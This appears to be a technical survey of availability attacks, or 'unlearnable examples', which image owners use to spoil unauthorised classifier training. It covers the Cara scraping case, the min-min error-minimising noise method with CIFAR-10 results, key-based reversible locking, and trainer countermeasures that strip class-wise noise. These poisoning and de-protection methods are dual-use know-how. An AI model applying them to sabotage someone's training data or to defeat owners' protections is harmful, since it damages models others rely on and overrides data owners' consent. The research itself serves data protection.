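# Availability attacks as a defence against unauthorised training on web-scraped data

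## What availability attacks are and why data owners use them

An availability attack is a slight change to training data, meant to lower the general performance of any model trained on it. Data owners use it as a defence. They alter their pictures before publishing them so that people can still view them, but a model trained on them without permission does badly on ordinary pictures. Researchers call an item altered in this way an unlearnable example. Most of their work concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, and most of it dates from 2021 or later.

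The scraping of Cara in August 2026 shows why data owners want such defences. Cara is a social platform for artists with 1.5 million registered users, launched by the photographer Jingna Zhang in 2023. Its pages carry "NoAI" tags marking the images as off limits for AI training, but three people still scraped it within ten days, as Nanda reported in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (2026). The first took over 12 million images despite Cara's anti-bot measures and left Zhang with a few thousand dollars in server fees. The scraper wrote on Reddit that collecting about 12 terabytes had cost him under $10, according to PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It* (2026).

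The second scraper had never scraped a site before and used generative AI tools to do it. According to Cara's timeline, which the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) gives in *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找*, the second dataset held about 9 million image addresses, and a third, a week later, held some 123,000 images together with users' names, locations and posts. The second dataset appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, which left it up on the grounds that it contained links and no copies of the works. The first scraper apologised and deleted his dataset, but that does not remove any copies other people had already made. Some defenders of the scraping told the artists not to post what they do not want others to use, which is hard advice to follow for people who post their work to get commissions.

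### What tags, blocking and the law can do

A NoAI tag is a line in a web page's code, or in the server's reply to a request. DeviantArt introduced it in *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets* (2022) and offered it to other platforms. The older and far more common robots.txt is a file listing the crawlers (programs that download pages automatically) that a site's owner wants to keep out. Both are requests that work only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey them, and many large operators do. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) set up their own websites to test which crawlers complied. Those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and the non-profit archive Common Crawl did, but ByteDance's did not. An individual can scrape pages with a script for a few dollars, and has even less reason to comply than ByteDance.

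Many data owners do not ask AI developers to leave their work out of training. Of the 203 professional artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Only 17 of the 10,000 most popular web domains carried the noai tag in October 2024. Publishers are better informed, but many of them do not block AI crawlers either. IPTC sets metadata standards for the news industry, and its *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports a more recent count of about 500 publishers, half of which blocked none of the 63 AI crawlers on IPTC's list.

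Access controls go further, because they block crawlers' requests rather than relying on crawlers not to make them. A service such as Cloudflare sits between a website and its visitors and blocks the crawlers it recognises. Liu and colleagues found this stronger than robots.txt, though the lists of crawlers were incomplete. In September 2026, a few weeks after its sale to KitBash, ArtStation, the portfolio site that many game artists use, switched on the NoAI tag for all new and existing projects and began working with Cloudflare to block known AI crawlers. ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) had left the tag to each artist's choice. ArtStation also conceded that no measure can make public artwork impossible to scrape, according to 80.lv's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, welcomed the change but pointed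 out that scrapers had already had years to take what was there.

More than a third of the crawler requests that can be classified come from bots that serve several purposes at once, according to *terms.txt* (2026). Blocking crawlers to prevent training may therefore also remove a site from search results, which is a serious problem for an artist looking for clients.

The strength of a data owner's legal claim depends on the country. Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rightholder has reserved the right, which for online content must be done in machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to honour these reservations, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues note in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective perturbations. In the United States, scraping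 public data for AI training is not clearly illegal. Singapore's data protection authority said in July 2026 that developers of generative AI may scrape publicly available data without consent. Even where owners have a right, they can enforce it only after their data has been used, and only if they find out who trained on it.

A tag or firewall also covers a picture only on the website that uses it, not copies posted elsewhere. Even within one platform, copies can escape an opt-out. Girdwood (2026), in *Pinterest's doubling down on Generative AI threatens to alienate tabletop artists*, reported that Pinterest's opt-out from AI training fails for images that other users have re-pinned. IPTC's standard puts the reservation into the image file as metadata, so it stays with the image when someone copies the file. But it is still only a request, and software that re-saves the image can remove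 it.

Liu and colleagues distinguish mechanisms that prevent people from acquiring content from mechanisms that limit its value once acquired. Availability attacks are the second kind. They alter an image's pixel values, so the change stays with every copy and needs no cooperation from the person who copies it. Cara took a similar approach when it integrated Glaze, a tool against the imitation of artists' styles by image generators, as PetaPixel described in *Cara’s Glaze Integration Provides Artists Protection Against AI Scraping* (2023). Such changes do not stop scrapers from copying images, so the protection depends entirely on how much they harm a model later trained on those images.

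### How an image classifier learns

A classifier takes in the brightness values of a picture's pixels and uses its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers, to compute a probability for each class. The trainer usually starts with random weights and needs a set of pictures, each labelled with its correct class. Experiments in this field usually use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The trainer uses 50,000 of them for training and holds back the other 10,000 as a test set.

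The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on a labelled picture. The common choice is

loss = −ln(p),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A model that guesses blindly among ten classes gives the right one p = 0.1, for a loss of 2.30. At p = 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The trainer moves all the weights a small step downhill:

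new weights = old weights − step size × gradient.

The trainer repeats this for one small batch of pictures after another, and goes through the whole training set many times.

When the loss on a picture is already close to zero, its gradient is generally close to zero too, so the picture hardly changes the weights. Training also favours any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not a person would regard it as the content of the picture. If every ship in the training set is on blue water and nothing else is, the model can identify the ships by the colour blue alone. A simple feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not in ordinary data, is called a shortcut.

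The trainer can catch such failures by running the finished model on a test set of pictures it has never seen and counting the share it gets right. When those pictures are unaltered, that share is the clean test accuracy, the main measure of protection in this literature. A standard network trained on unprotected CIFAR-10 gets roughly 95% right, and random guessing gets 10%, the chance level. The protection is stronger the closer a model trained on protected data comes to 10%. Accuracy on the training pictures doesn't measure protection, because a model that has learned a shortcut can score nearly 100% on them.

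The protector, the owner or platform that alters the data before publishing it, computes the slope of the loss for each pixel instead of each weight. It holds the model's weights fixed and shifts each pixel slightly in whichever direction produces the intended effect. Together, these shifts form a perturbation, and a perturbation budget limits them, commonly to 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel value.

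This calculation needs a model, but the protector does not have the one that matters, because a stranger will train it later. The protector therefore uses their own model, called the surrogate, and relies on transfer, the effect of a perturbation on models other than the one it was computed on. Zhang and colleagues explain that a perturbation computed on one network often fools another trained independently, because networks of this kind rely on faint statistical patterns in images that people disregard. Transfer can still fail, so how far it holds needs to be checked for each method.

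### What the protector controls and does not know

The unauthorised trainer scrapes the published data and trains a model on them without permission. The protector acts only once, by modifying the data before release, whereas the trainer makes every later decision and can examine the protected files first.

The protector does not know the architecture of the trainer's model, the training method, or how the pictures will be processed first (by resizing, compression or a deliberate attempt to clean them). The trainer may begin with a pretrained model, which has already learned from other data, or may mix the protected pictures with unprotected ones from elsewhere. The labels may differ from those the protector expected. An artist who protects only their own portfolio is in a weaker position here than a platform like Cara, which could in principle alter every upload. If a countermeasure appears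 two years after release, the trainer can apply it to files already collected, which the protector cannot recall.

These conditions change which tests are most useful for judging a claim of protection. Security researchers usually treat an attacker with full access to the target model as the informative worst case. Zhang and colleagues point out that full access is the easy case for a protector, and that a target the protector has never seen is a harder test. They also grade methods by the manipulations the methods have survived, which range from none, through routine steps like compression, to countermeasures designed against the specific protection. They write that claims of protection most often fail against these designed countermeasures. Their survey covers more than unlearnable examples, and they found that most of the protective methods in it had been tested mainly against opponents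 who adapt little or not at all.

Papers on availability attacks use "attacker" for different sides, so it helps to check which side a paper means. In the older literature, the attacker is the person who tampers with the training data, so the person protecting the data is the attacker and the unauthorised trainer is the victim. Zhang and colleagues reverse this and call the trainer the adversary. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "attacks" for methods that restore the value of protected data, which makes them countermeasures to what others call availability attacks.

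### Neighbouring techniques

The word "availability" comes from computer security, which distinguishes attacks that make a system generally useless from attacks that make it do a specific wrong thing. Several other techniques also tamper with data or models, or have a similar name, but are used for different purposes.

- Adversarial examples at test time leave training alone and fool a finished model: faint noise on a portrait makes a face-recognition service match it to the wrong person.
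- A backdoor keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs and makes it fail when a trigger appears, as when a traffic-sign classifier takes any stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed limit.
- Targeted poisoning alters training data to bring about one chosen mistake, for example a spam filter that works normally but lets through the messages of a single sender.
- Machine unlearning removes the influence of certain records from a model that has already learned from them, say after a patient withdraws consent to the use of a scan.

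An availability attack acts before training and aims to reduce the model's performance on all inputs. A classifier trained on protected photographs of cats and dogs, for example, should be unable to tell ordinary cats from ordinary dogs. Li and colleagues distinguish unlearnable data from data poisoning mainly by intent, which is to protect data in the first case and to sabotage a model in the second. That seems right about motives, but the technical difference is small, since someone could sabotage a hospital's model by slipping the same altered files into its training set.

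### From sabotage to data protection

The earliest research on availability attacks treated them as sabotage. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov showed how an attacker could ruin a support vector machine, a classifier that draws the boundary with the widest possible gap between two classes. The attacker adds a mislabelled point to the training set and moves it step by step in the direction that most increases the error on held-out data. When the classifier had to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, a single such point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

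Availability attacks were difficult to extend to deep networks. An attacker can calculate how a trained support vector machine changes when a training point moves, but no such formula exists for a deep network, so finding a perturbation's exact effect would require retraining the network after every small change. Two works from 2019 found ways around this problem. TensorClog, by Juncheng Shen and colleagues, optimises perturbations to shrink the gradients, so that training stalls at a high loss. Ji Feng, Qi-Zhi Cai and Zhi-Hua Zhou trained a second network to produce the perturbations, adjusting it so that a classifier trained on the perturbed pictures did worse on clean ones. Later papers call this method DeepConfuse.

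The idea of poisoning one's own data for protection predates 2021, the field's usual starting date, as user privacy was already the stated purpose of TensorClog. In 2021, Hanxun Huang and colleagues published *Unlearnable Examples*, which gave the approach its name. Li and colleagues count the paper's error-minimising noise as the first notable attempt at unlearnable data. Research into both creating and undoing this protection expanded quickly afterwards.

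The methods that followed fall into three families. Error-minimising methods alter each picture so that a model's loss on it is already close to zero, so the model learns little from it. Adversarial methods alter pictures so that a surrogate model assigns them to another class, and a model trained on them learns to associate the features of one class with the label of another. Shortcut-based methods do not use a surrogate. They add a pattern, designed in advance for each class, that is easier to learn than anything in the original picture.

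## The two goals: useless for training, unchanged for viewers

All three families aim to make the trainer's model fail and to keep the data looking unchanged to people. Papers usually treat the first goal as a quantity to maximise and the second as a limit on how much the protector may change the data.

### Protection as a two-level problem

As Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) write it in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, the first goal takes two lines:

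choose δ to maximise the average of L(F(x; θ(δ)), y) over clean pictures (x, y) from D,

where θ(δ) is the θ that minimises L(F(x₁ + δ₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(F(xₙ + δₙ; θ), yₙ).

- x₁ to xₙ are the pictures that the protector will publish, each a list of brightness values, and y₁ to yₙ are their labels.
- δ₁ to δₙ are the perturbations added to them, and δ stands for the whole set.
- F(x; θ) is the output of the trainer's network for a picture x when its weights are θ.
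- L is the loss, which is high when that output is wrong.
- D is the supply of ordinary pictures on which the finished model will have to work.
- θ(δ) is the set of weights the trainer ends up with, which depends on the perturbations.

The second line is ordinary training, in which the trainer picks the weights that give the lowest loss on the perturbed pictures they have. The first line is the protector's choice, made before training and in anticipation of it. The two losses are measured on different pictures, so training can appear to go perfectly while the model becomes useless.

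A deep network has no exact formula for θ(δ), so the protector would have to trace how a small change in δ affects every step of training and so the final weights. With batches of 128 pictures, 100 passes through CIFAR-10 take about 39,000 steps. After tracing all of them, the protector could adjust the set's 154 million brightness values once, and would then have to train again and repeat the calculation. They also do not know F. Fowl and colleagues recount two attempts to avoid tracing the whole of training. Following only the first few steps proved ineffective against deep networks, and formulas that estimate each picture's influence on a finished model are unreliable for such networks.

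Each of the three families therefore solves an easier problem instead. Error-minimising methods keep both levels but aim for a low loss on the protected pictures. Adversarial methods freeze a surrogate trained on clean pictures, which leaves only one level. Shortcut-based methods use neither level. In their basic forms, none of these methods includes the quantity in the first line, the trained model's loss on clean pictures. The protector can measure that loss only by training a model on the protected pictures.

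The original aim of unlearnable examples was a model that does no better than random guessing on ordinary pictures, so the highest possible loss is not quite what a protector needs either. Fang, Li and colleagues point out in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* that most later methods left this aim out of their formulas. The paper adds a penalty for the surrogate equal to the average squared gap between the probability it gives each class and 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the penalty is 0 for a model that gives every class 10%, and 0.09 for a model that is certain of one class, whether or not that class is correct.

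Accuracy below chance does not necessarily protect data better than accuracy at chance, because a model's errors can be informative. A classifier that calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat scores 0%, but anyone who notices can repair it by swapping the two names. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) set a stricter goal, that the data should not help with any task, whatever labels the trainer uses.

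### Limits on the perturbation

The viewer's goal is usually written as ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε, meaning that the size of each picture's perturbation δᵢ must not exceed the budget ε. Two measures of size are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single brightness value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Papers rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so 8 levels become 8/255, or about 0.031.

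*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) lists the limits that earlier methods used, which were an L-infinity norm of 8/255 for five methods with a surrogate and an L2 norm of 1 for two shortcut-based methods. The L-infinity limit lets every colour value change by up to 8 levels out of 255, whatever the picture's size, but an L2 limit means little unless the size is known. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so changing every value by 8 levels gives an L2 norm of 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74. An L2 norm of 1 allows a change of 4.6 levels in every value of that picture, or of all 255 levels in a single value. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the same norm allows a change of less than 0.7 of a level in every value.

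Papers also report how far the protected picture is from the original. The oldest measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / RMS),

where RMS is the root-mean-square change in levels, the square root of the average squared change. Higher is closer. A shift of 8 levels in every value gives 20 × log₁₀(31.9) = 30.1 dB. An RMS change of 6 levels gives 32.6 dB, and each halving of the change adds 6 dB.

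The RMS change cannot exceed the largest change, so a limit of 8 levels guarantees a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB, and a limit of 4 levels at least 36.1 dB. Some published figures fall below these minimums. *DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with earlier ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At a stated limit of 8 levels, it reports 29.1 dB for error-minimising noise and 23.3 dB for REM, a sturdier variant. The second figure corresponds to an RMS change of 17 levels. For its own method, it states a limit of 4 levels but reports 32.9 dB, an RMS change of nearly 6. Either the pictures changed by more than the stated limits or the PSNR was not calculated in the usual way. In both cases, the claim that DiffUE works with half the maximum change of earlier methods is doubtful.

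PSNR also doesn't depend on how the changes are arranged across the picture. If every value in a photograph rises by 8 levels, the picture looks slightly lighter. If a random half of the values rise by 8 and the rest fall by 8, a clear sky turns grainy. Both changes give a PSNR of 30.1 dB. The structural similarity index (SSIM) distinguishes them better because it compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures one small window at a time. Identical pictures score 1, the lighter photograph stays near 1, and the grainy sky scores lower.

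LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes two pictures through a trained neural network classifier and measures the distance between the signals they produce in its inner layers, after rescaling (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020, *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*). Identical pictures score 0. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS agreed well with viewers across seven kinds of perturbation, whereas L2 and PSNR disagree with human vision on blurs and small displacements. But protectors design their perturbations to disturb this kind of network. Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *AuraMask*, warn that a perturbation may disrupt a learned measure along with its target, and recommend also using a fixed formula such as SSIM.

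### What viewers notice

Most studies with human viewers used perturbations made for other purposes, but with the same size limits. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers tried to pick the perturbed photograph in each of 30 pairs of face photographs at each limit. At a limit of 4 levels, they did no better than guessing. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 viewers rated differences on a three-point scale. Their average rating stayed below "perceptible but not annoying" up to 8 levels, and was much closer to "annoying" at 16 and 32 levels.

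Two perturbations with the same limit can differ greatly in visibility. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people looked at 40 pictures from four methods, all with a limit of 16 levels, and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They chose 84% of one method's pictures and about 30% of another's. Since every picture was perturbed and each person had to choose half, these figures rank the methods but do not measure how often people would notice a change unprompted.

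Meerza and colleagues ran the study that most directly addresses a data owner's question. They showed 26 photographers, 13 digital artists and 17 social media creators clean and protected versions of 20 pictures and asked whether each version was usable. The participants accepted 98.5% of the clean pictures and the same share of those protected with DiffUE. At a stated limit of 4 levels, half the usual one, they accepted 56.5% of the pictures with error-minimising noise and 19.2% of those with REM. These two results are far worse than those of the face study, where participants were only guessing at 4 levels. People who work with pictures probably look harder, and the noise patterns differ, but the odd PSNR figures in Meerza and colleagues' paper are also a reason to doubt that the real changes stayed within 4 levels.

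Participants in a study by Meerza and colleagues rejected many pictures altered within a stated limit of 4 levels. If that limit is right, the result counts against the common view, repeated by Liu, Chen and Zhang, that a limit of 8 levels is imperceptible. But the participants saw the clean version in the same set, whereas someone scrolling past a picture has no original to compare it with. A protector can treat 8 levels as a convention for comparing papers, and should show samples to the people who will use the pictures.

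### Why the goals conflict

Every perturbation that fits within 4 levels also fits within 8, so a larger budget cannot weaken the best protection available. Fowl and colleagues' method, for example, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 40% at 4 levels and to 6% at 8. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gain in *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, where they protected 100 ImageNet classes and trained five kinds of network on them. Average accuracy was 6.8% at 4 levels, 3.8% at 8 and 1.6% at 16, while PSNR fell from 41.3 to 30.7 dB. Against a trainer who takes no countermeasures, the smallest budget protected the images nearly as well as the largest.

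The two goals conflict more when the trainer uses countermeasures. A trainer who cleans an image without ruining it removes detail that people would not miss, which is also where a protector tries to hide a perturbation. REM is built to survive adversarial training, and Meerza and colleagues' participants liked it least. But SEM, which is also built to resist adversarial training, did slightly better with them, at 61.5%, than plain error-minimising noise. How much viewers dislike a perturbation therefore depends partly on its pattern, and not only on how much protection it gives.

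Some methods set no limit on the norm. CUDA applies a slightly different blur to each class, replacing every pixel value with a weighted mix of its neighbours. Flat areas barely change, while values along a sharp edge may move by dozens of levels. One-pixel shortcuts alter a single pixel, in the same place for all pictures of a class. If that pixel goes from black to white, the L-infinity norm is the largest possible, but on a CIFAR-10 picture the L2 norm is 1.73 and the PSNR is 30.1 dB. Shifting every value by 8 levels gives almost exactly the same L2 norm and PSNR, but a viewer would see faint grain instead of a white dot.

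For methods like these, "unchanged" means that people can still recognise the content and use the picture, even if they can find the alteration. DiffUE goes further. It encodes a picture as 512 numbers describing its overall content and a second code for fine detail, then changes the 512 numbers and regenerates the picture. The result may have softer light or a different tone. An optional mode makes deliberate changes, such as giving a portrait curly hair. Such changes may suit a profile picture, but not a press photograph or a medical scan, where the altered detail could be important.

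### What different protectors want

A person hiding their identity only needs the model to fail on pictures of them. In the two-line formula, D then contains only those pictures, and success is measured by the model's accuracy on them alone. Fowl and colleagues tested this on a face dataset by perturbing only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect. The model's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%, compared with 16% when error-minimising noise was used. The effect was just as selective when Meerza and colleagues used DiffUE to protect only the frogs in CIFAR-10. The model mistook frogs for horses, dogs or cats but still recognised the other nine classes.

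That person wants the image "unchanged" partly out of vanity. Lagogiannis and colleagues note that Fawkes, a tool that alters portraits against face recognition, had nearly a million downloads, but few people regularly use such tools, partly because visible flaws spoil how they want to look. AuraMask therefore builds the perturbation into filters that imitate popular Instagram ones, instead of trying to make it invisible. In a study with 630 participants, people found these filters significantly more acceptable than earlier tools. AuraMask prevents a trained system from matching two photographs and does not affect training, but the finding about what people accept applies to both kinds of protection.

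A platform that protects all its users' pictures faces the full problem, with D containing every one of them. It also has to process uploads as they arrive, but Fowl and colleagues point out that error-minimising methods need the whole dataset at once. The platform's interests also differ from its users'. Fowl and colleagues expect social media companies to use such methods both for privacy and to keep the competitive advantage of holding large amounts of user data. A company can publish perturbed pictures and still train on the originals it keeps.

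### Protection that licensed users can undo

An owner who sells access to a dataset has a third requirement: paying customers must get its full value for training. An early proposal, *Protect the Intellectual Property of Dataset against Unauthorized Use* (2021), had licensed users send the protected data to a cloud platform, which restored the clean version. Peng and Chen (2022), in *Learnability Lock*, give customers a key instead. Their simpler version changes each brightness value x to

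x′ = w × x + b,

with a separate w and b for each position in the picture and each class. On the 0-to-1 scale, w stays within ε/2 of 1 and b within ε/2 of 0, which keeps the total change within ε. Peng and Chen find the values by alternating between training a surrogate and adjusting w and b to lower its loss, as in error-minimising methods.

The values of w and b are the key. If w = 1.01 and b = −0.015 at some position, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.591 and a value of 0.1 becomes 0.086. The same key therefore produces different perturbations on different pictures, which makes them harder to spot than a fixed pattern. A customer recovers 0.6 by computing (0.591 + 0.015) / 1.01. For CIFAR-10 the key is 61,440 numbers, which is far smaller than the dataset. A second version replaces w and b with small convolutional networks, which lets the owner choose the size of the key. Unlocking then requires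 repeated approximation and leaves a very small error.

On CIFAR-10, a network reached 91.6% accuracy when trained on the original data, 12.4% on the locked data and 90.7% on the data after unlocking. When the data was unlocked with a key made separately for the same dataset, accuracy reached only 14.8%. An owner can therefore give each customer a separately locked copy, so that one leaked key does not unlock the other copies.

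A scraper without the key for a class could work it out by comparing original pictures with their locked copies. Each position has two unknowns, so two such pairs are enough in principle, although rounding to whole brightness levels means that the scraper would need more. An artist who posted some of the same works unprotected years ago may already have supplied these pairs. To unlock the pictures, the scraper also needs the right label for each one and files that nobody has recompressed since their release, because otherwise the inverse calculation is slightly off.

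A customer can also unlock the data and pass them on. To address this, Wang and colleagues first embed an invisible watermark in each picture, a 64-bit message that identifies the owner, and then add one perturbation per class. Customers receive the perturbations through a secure channel and subtract them, but the watermark stays. Because the perturbation interferes with reading the message, Wang and colleagues train two models to read it, one for pictures with the perturbation and one for pictures without. With perturbations limited to 8 levels on the 100 ImageNet classes, average accuracy was 3.8% for models trained on the protected data, 71.9% after subtraction and 72.8% on the originals. Both message-reading models got fewer than 0.3% of the bits wrong. The watermark helps to prove who owns leaked pictures, but it cannot undo the leak.

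They use a fixed perturbation for each class, which keeps the key small but makes it easier to steal than Peng and Chen's. Someone with a single original and its protected copy can recover nearly all of the perturbation for that class, apart from the faint watermark. Zhang and colleagues point out that with reversible face filters, an adversary can target whatever a trusted party can undo, so key handling becomes part of the security problem.

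*Ungeneralizable Examples* (2024) avoids keys by altering the data so that only one authorised network can learn from them, which ties the customer to that network. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) offers a similar restriction for models that are already trained. The owner recodes a picture or document so that only one designated model processes it correctly. This controls who can analyse the content rather than who can train on it.

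## Error-minimising noise

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) used noise to lower the surrogate's loss on the protected pictures, instead of tracing a future model's whole training. They reasoned that a model has nothing to learn from a picture on which it makes almost no error. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) treats the same objective as a workable substitute for that tracing when protecting data from models that handle both images and text.

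### How the protector computes the noise

In the notation of the previous section, with F now standing for the surrogate, the objective is

minimise over θ the average of [ the minimum over δᵢ of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

The protector adjusts both the weights θ and the noise δ to lower the same loss, hence the name "min-min objective". Huang and colleagues alternate between the two, starting from a surrogate with random weights:

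1. Train the surrogate for M steps on the pictures with their current noise.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the slope of the loss for every brightness value in every picture. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss: new value = old value − α × sign(slope).
3. Clip the result, so that no value lies further than ε from the original. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each picture has had T moves.
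4. Count how many of the protected pictures the surrogate gets wrong. If this error rate is still above a threshold, go back to step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 together are projected gradient descent. With a plus sign in place of the minus sign, the same steps would raise the loss and produce an adversarial example.

For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, M is 10, T is 20, α is a tenth of the budget and the threshold is 1%. With a budget of 8 levels, each move is 0.8 of a level. If the slope stays positive, a brightness value of 120 falls to 112 in ten moves, and clipping keeps it there for the other ten.

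Huang and colleagues keep M small on purpose. With batches of 128 pictures, ten steps cover only 1,280 of the 50,000 pictures before the protector updates the noise on all of them. At that point the surrogate has learned little about what cats or ships look like, so most of the reduction in loss has to come from the noise. If the surrogate trained to the end before each update, it would already classify most of the pictures correctly by their content, and the noise could lower the loss only a little further.

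### Why a low loss stops learning

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of the correct class and the loss is −ln(p), the slope of the loss with respect to that class's score is p − 1. When p is 0.40, the loss is 0.92 and the slope is −0.60. When p is 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the slope is −0.01.

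For each wrong class, the slope equals the probability that the model gives that class. These slopes add up to 0.60 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40, and to 0.01 when it gives it 0.99. The gradient for every weight in the network is a combination of these slopes, so, other things being equal, a picture at 0.99 moves the weights about a sixtieth as far as a picture at 0.40.

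These numbers apply to the surrogate at the end of the loop. The trainer starts with a new model, whose loss on ten classes begins near 2.3, the level of random guessing, whether or not the images are protected. The loss falls only once the model has learned something, and the protector needs the model to learn the noise.

### Results on four datasets

Huang and colleagues computed the noise with ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. They then trained VGG-11, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on the protected pictures. The datasets were SVHN (photographed house-number digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and 100 classes of ImageNet. The noise could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels in the first three datasets, but their appendix gives a limit of 16 for ImageNet.

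Clean test accuracy of ResNet-18, before and after protection:

| Dataset | Chance level | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10% | 96.02% → 8.22% | 95.98% → 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 1% | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% |

The two ImageNet baselines differ because the sample-wise experiment used only a fifth of the images, to save time. With 100 classes, sample-wise noise left accuracy at 12 to 15 times chance, so the models still learned something. Class-wise noise brought accuracy much closer to chance.

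The noise transferred well to ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within about three points of ResNet-18's. VGG-11, an older design, reached 29.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise noise and 35.91% on SVHN.

Later runs of sample-wise noise with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 mostly gave weaker protection than the original 19.93%. Zhu, Miao and colleagues measured 24.17% in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), and Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues measured 24.56% in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023). An earlier paper by the same group, *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022), reports 32.83%. A protector should therefore expect between 20% and 33%, depending on the training setup.

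Trainers routinely vary their pictures at random during training, which is called augmentation. The main experiments already included shifts, crops, flips and rotations, so Huang and colleagues tested four stronger kinds on CIFAR-10:

| Augmentation | What it does | Sample-wise | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | blanks out a square | 19.30% | 14.62% |
| CutMix | mixes in a patch of another picture | 22.40% | 16.19% |
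| Fast AutoAugment | varies contrast, sharpness, rotation and more | 42.70% | 22.89% |
| Mixup | blends two whole pictures and their labels | 58.51% | 17.63% |

Mixup restored the highest accuracy of the augmentations tested, 58.51%. Zhu and colleagues got only 27.22% with Mixup in 2026, so the protection's weakness against it may depend on details of the training. Adversarial training weakened the protection far more, restoring accuracy to about 85%.

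### One perturbation per picture or one per class

Class-wise noise takes less computation than sample-wise noise. The protector keeps one perturbation for each class and updates it on each picture of that class in turn, taking only one step per picture so that the perturbation does not fit any single picture too closely. Huang and colleagues computed the noise from a fifth of the training set and added it to the whole set. For CIFAR-10, this took about 10% of the time needed to train a standard model, compared with 60% for sample-wise noise. A platform could also add a finished perturbation to each new upload immediately, provided it knows the picture's class.

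The pattern doesn't have to come from the protector's own pictures. Huang and colleagues shrank ImageNet pictures to 32 × 32 pixels, computed class-wise noise on them and added it to the CIFAR-10 pictures, matching classes by appearance, for example airliners to airplanes, zebras to horses and oxen to deer. Three networks trained on the result ended at around 10% accuracy, lower than with noise computed on CIFAR-10. The networks learned some useful features in the first epoch (one pass through the training set), possibly because the ImageNet classes are narrower than those of CIFAR-10.

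Sample-wise noise is made for a single picture, so Huang and colleagues tested whether it works in another dataset by moving the pictures along with their noise. They added protected ship pictures from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. The model recognised 60% of clean ships early in training but could no longer recognise them by the end. A picture can therefore stay protected when a scraper adds it to a different dataset from the one the owner used to compute the noise.

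The main drawback of class-wise noise is that a trainer can find it. Every picture in a class contains the same pattern but different content, so averaging the pictures can reveal the pattern, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed in 2023. A single leaked original also exposes it, as with the reversible class perturbations in the previous section. Yu, Zhang and colleagues had already warned of this in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021).

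A trainer can remove the pattern without any of the original pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues first train a linear classifier on the protected pictures. For CIFAR-10, it learns ten lists of 3,072 weights, with one list per class and one weight per brightness value, and these lists come to resemble the class patterns. The trainer then treats the lists as directions, subtracts the part of each picture that lies along them, and trains an ordinary network on what remains. For class-wise error-minimising noise, this raised accuracy from 14.49% to 89.98%, close to the 90.16% for clean pictures processed the same way. For sample-wise noise, accuracy reached 65.17%.

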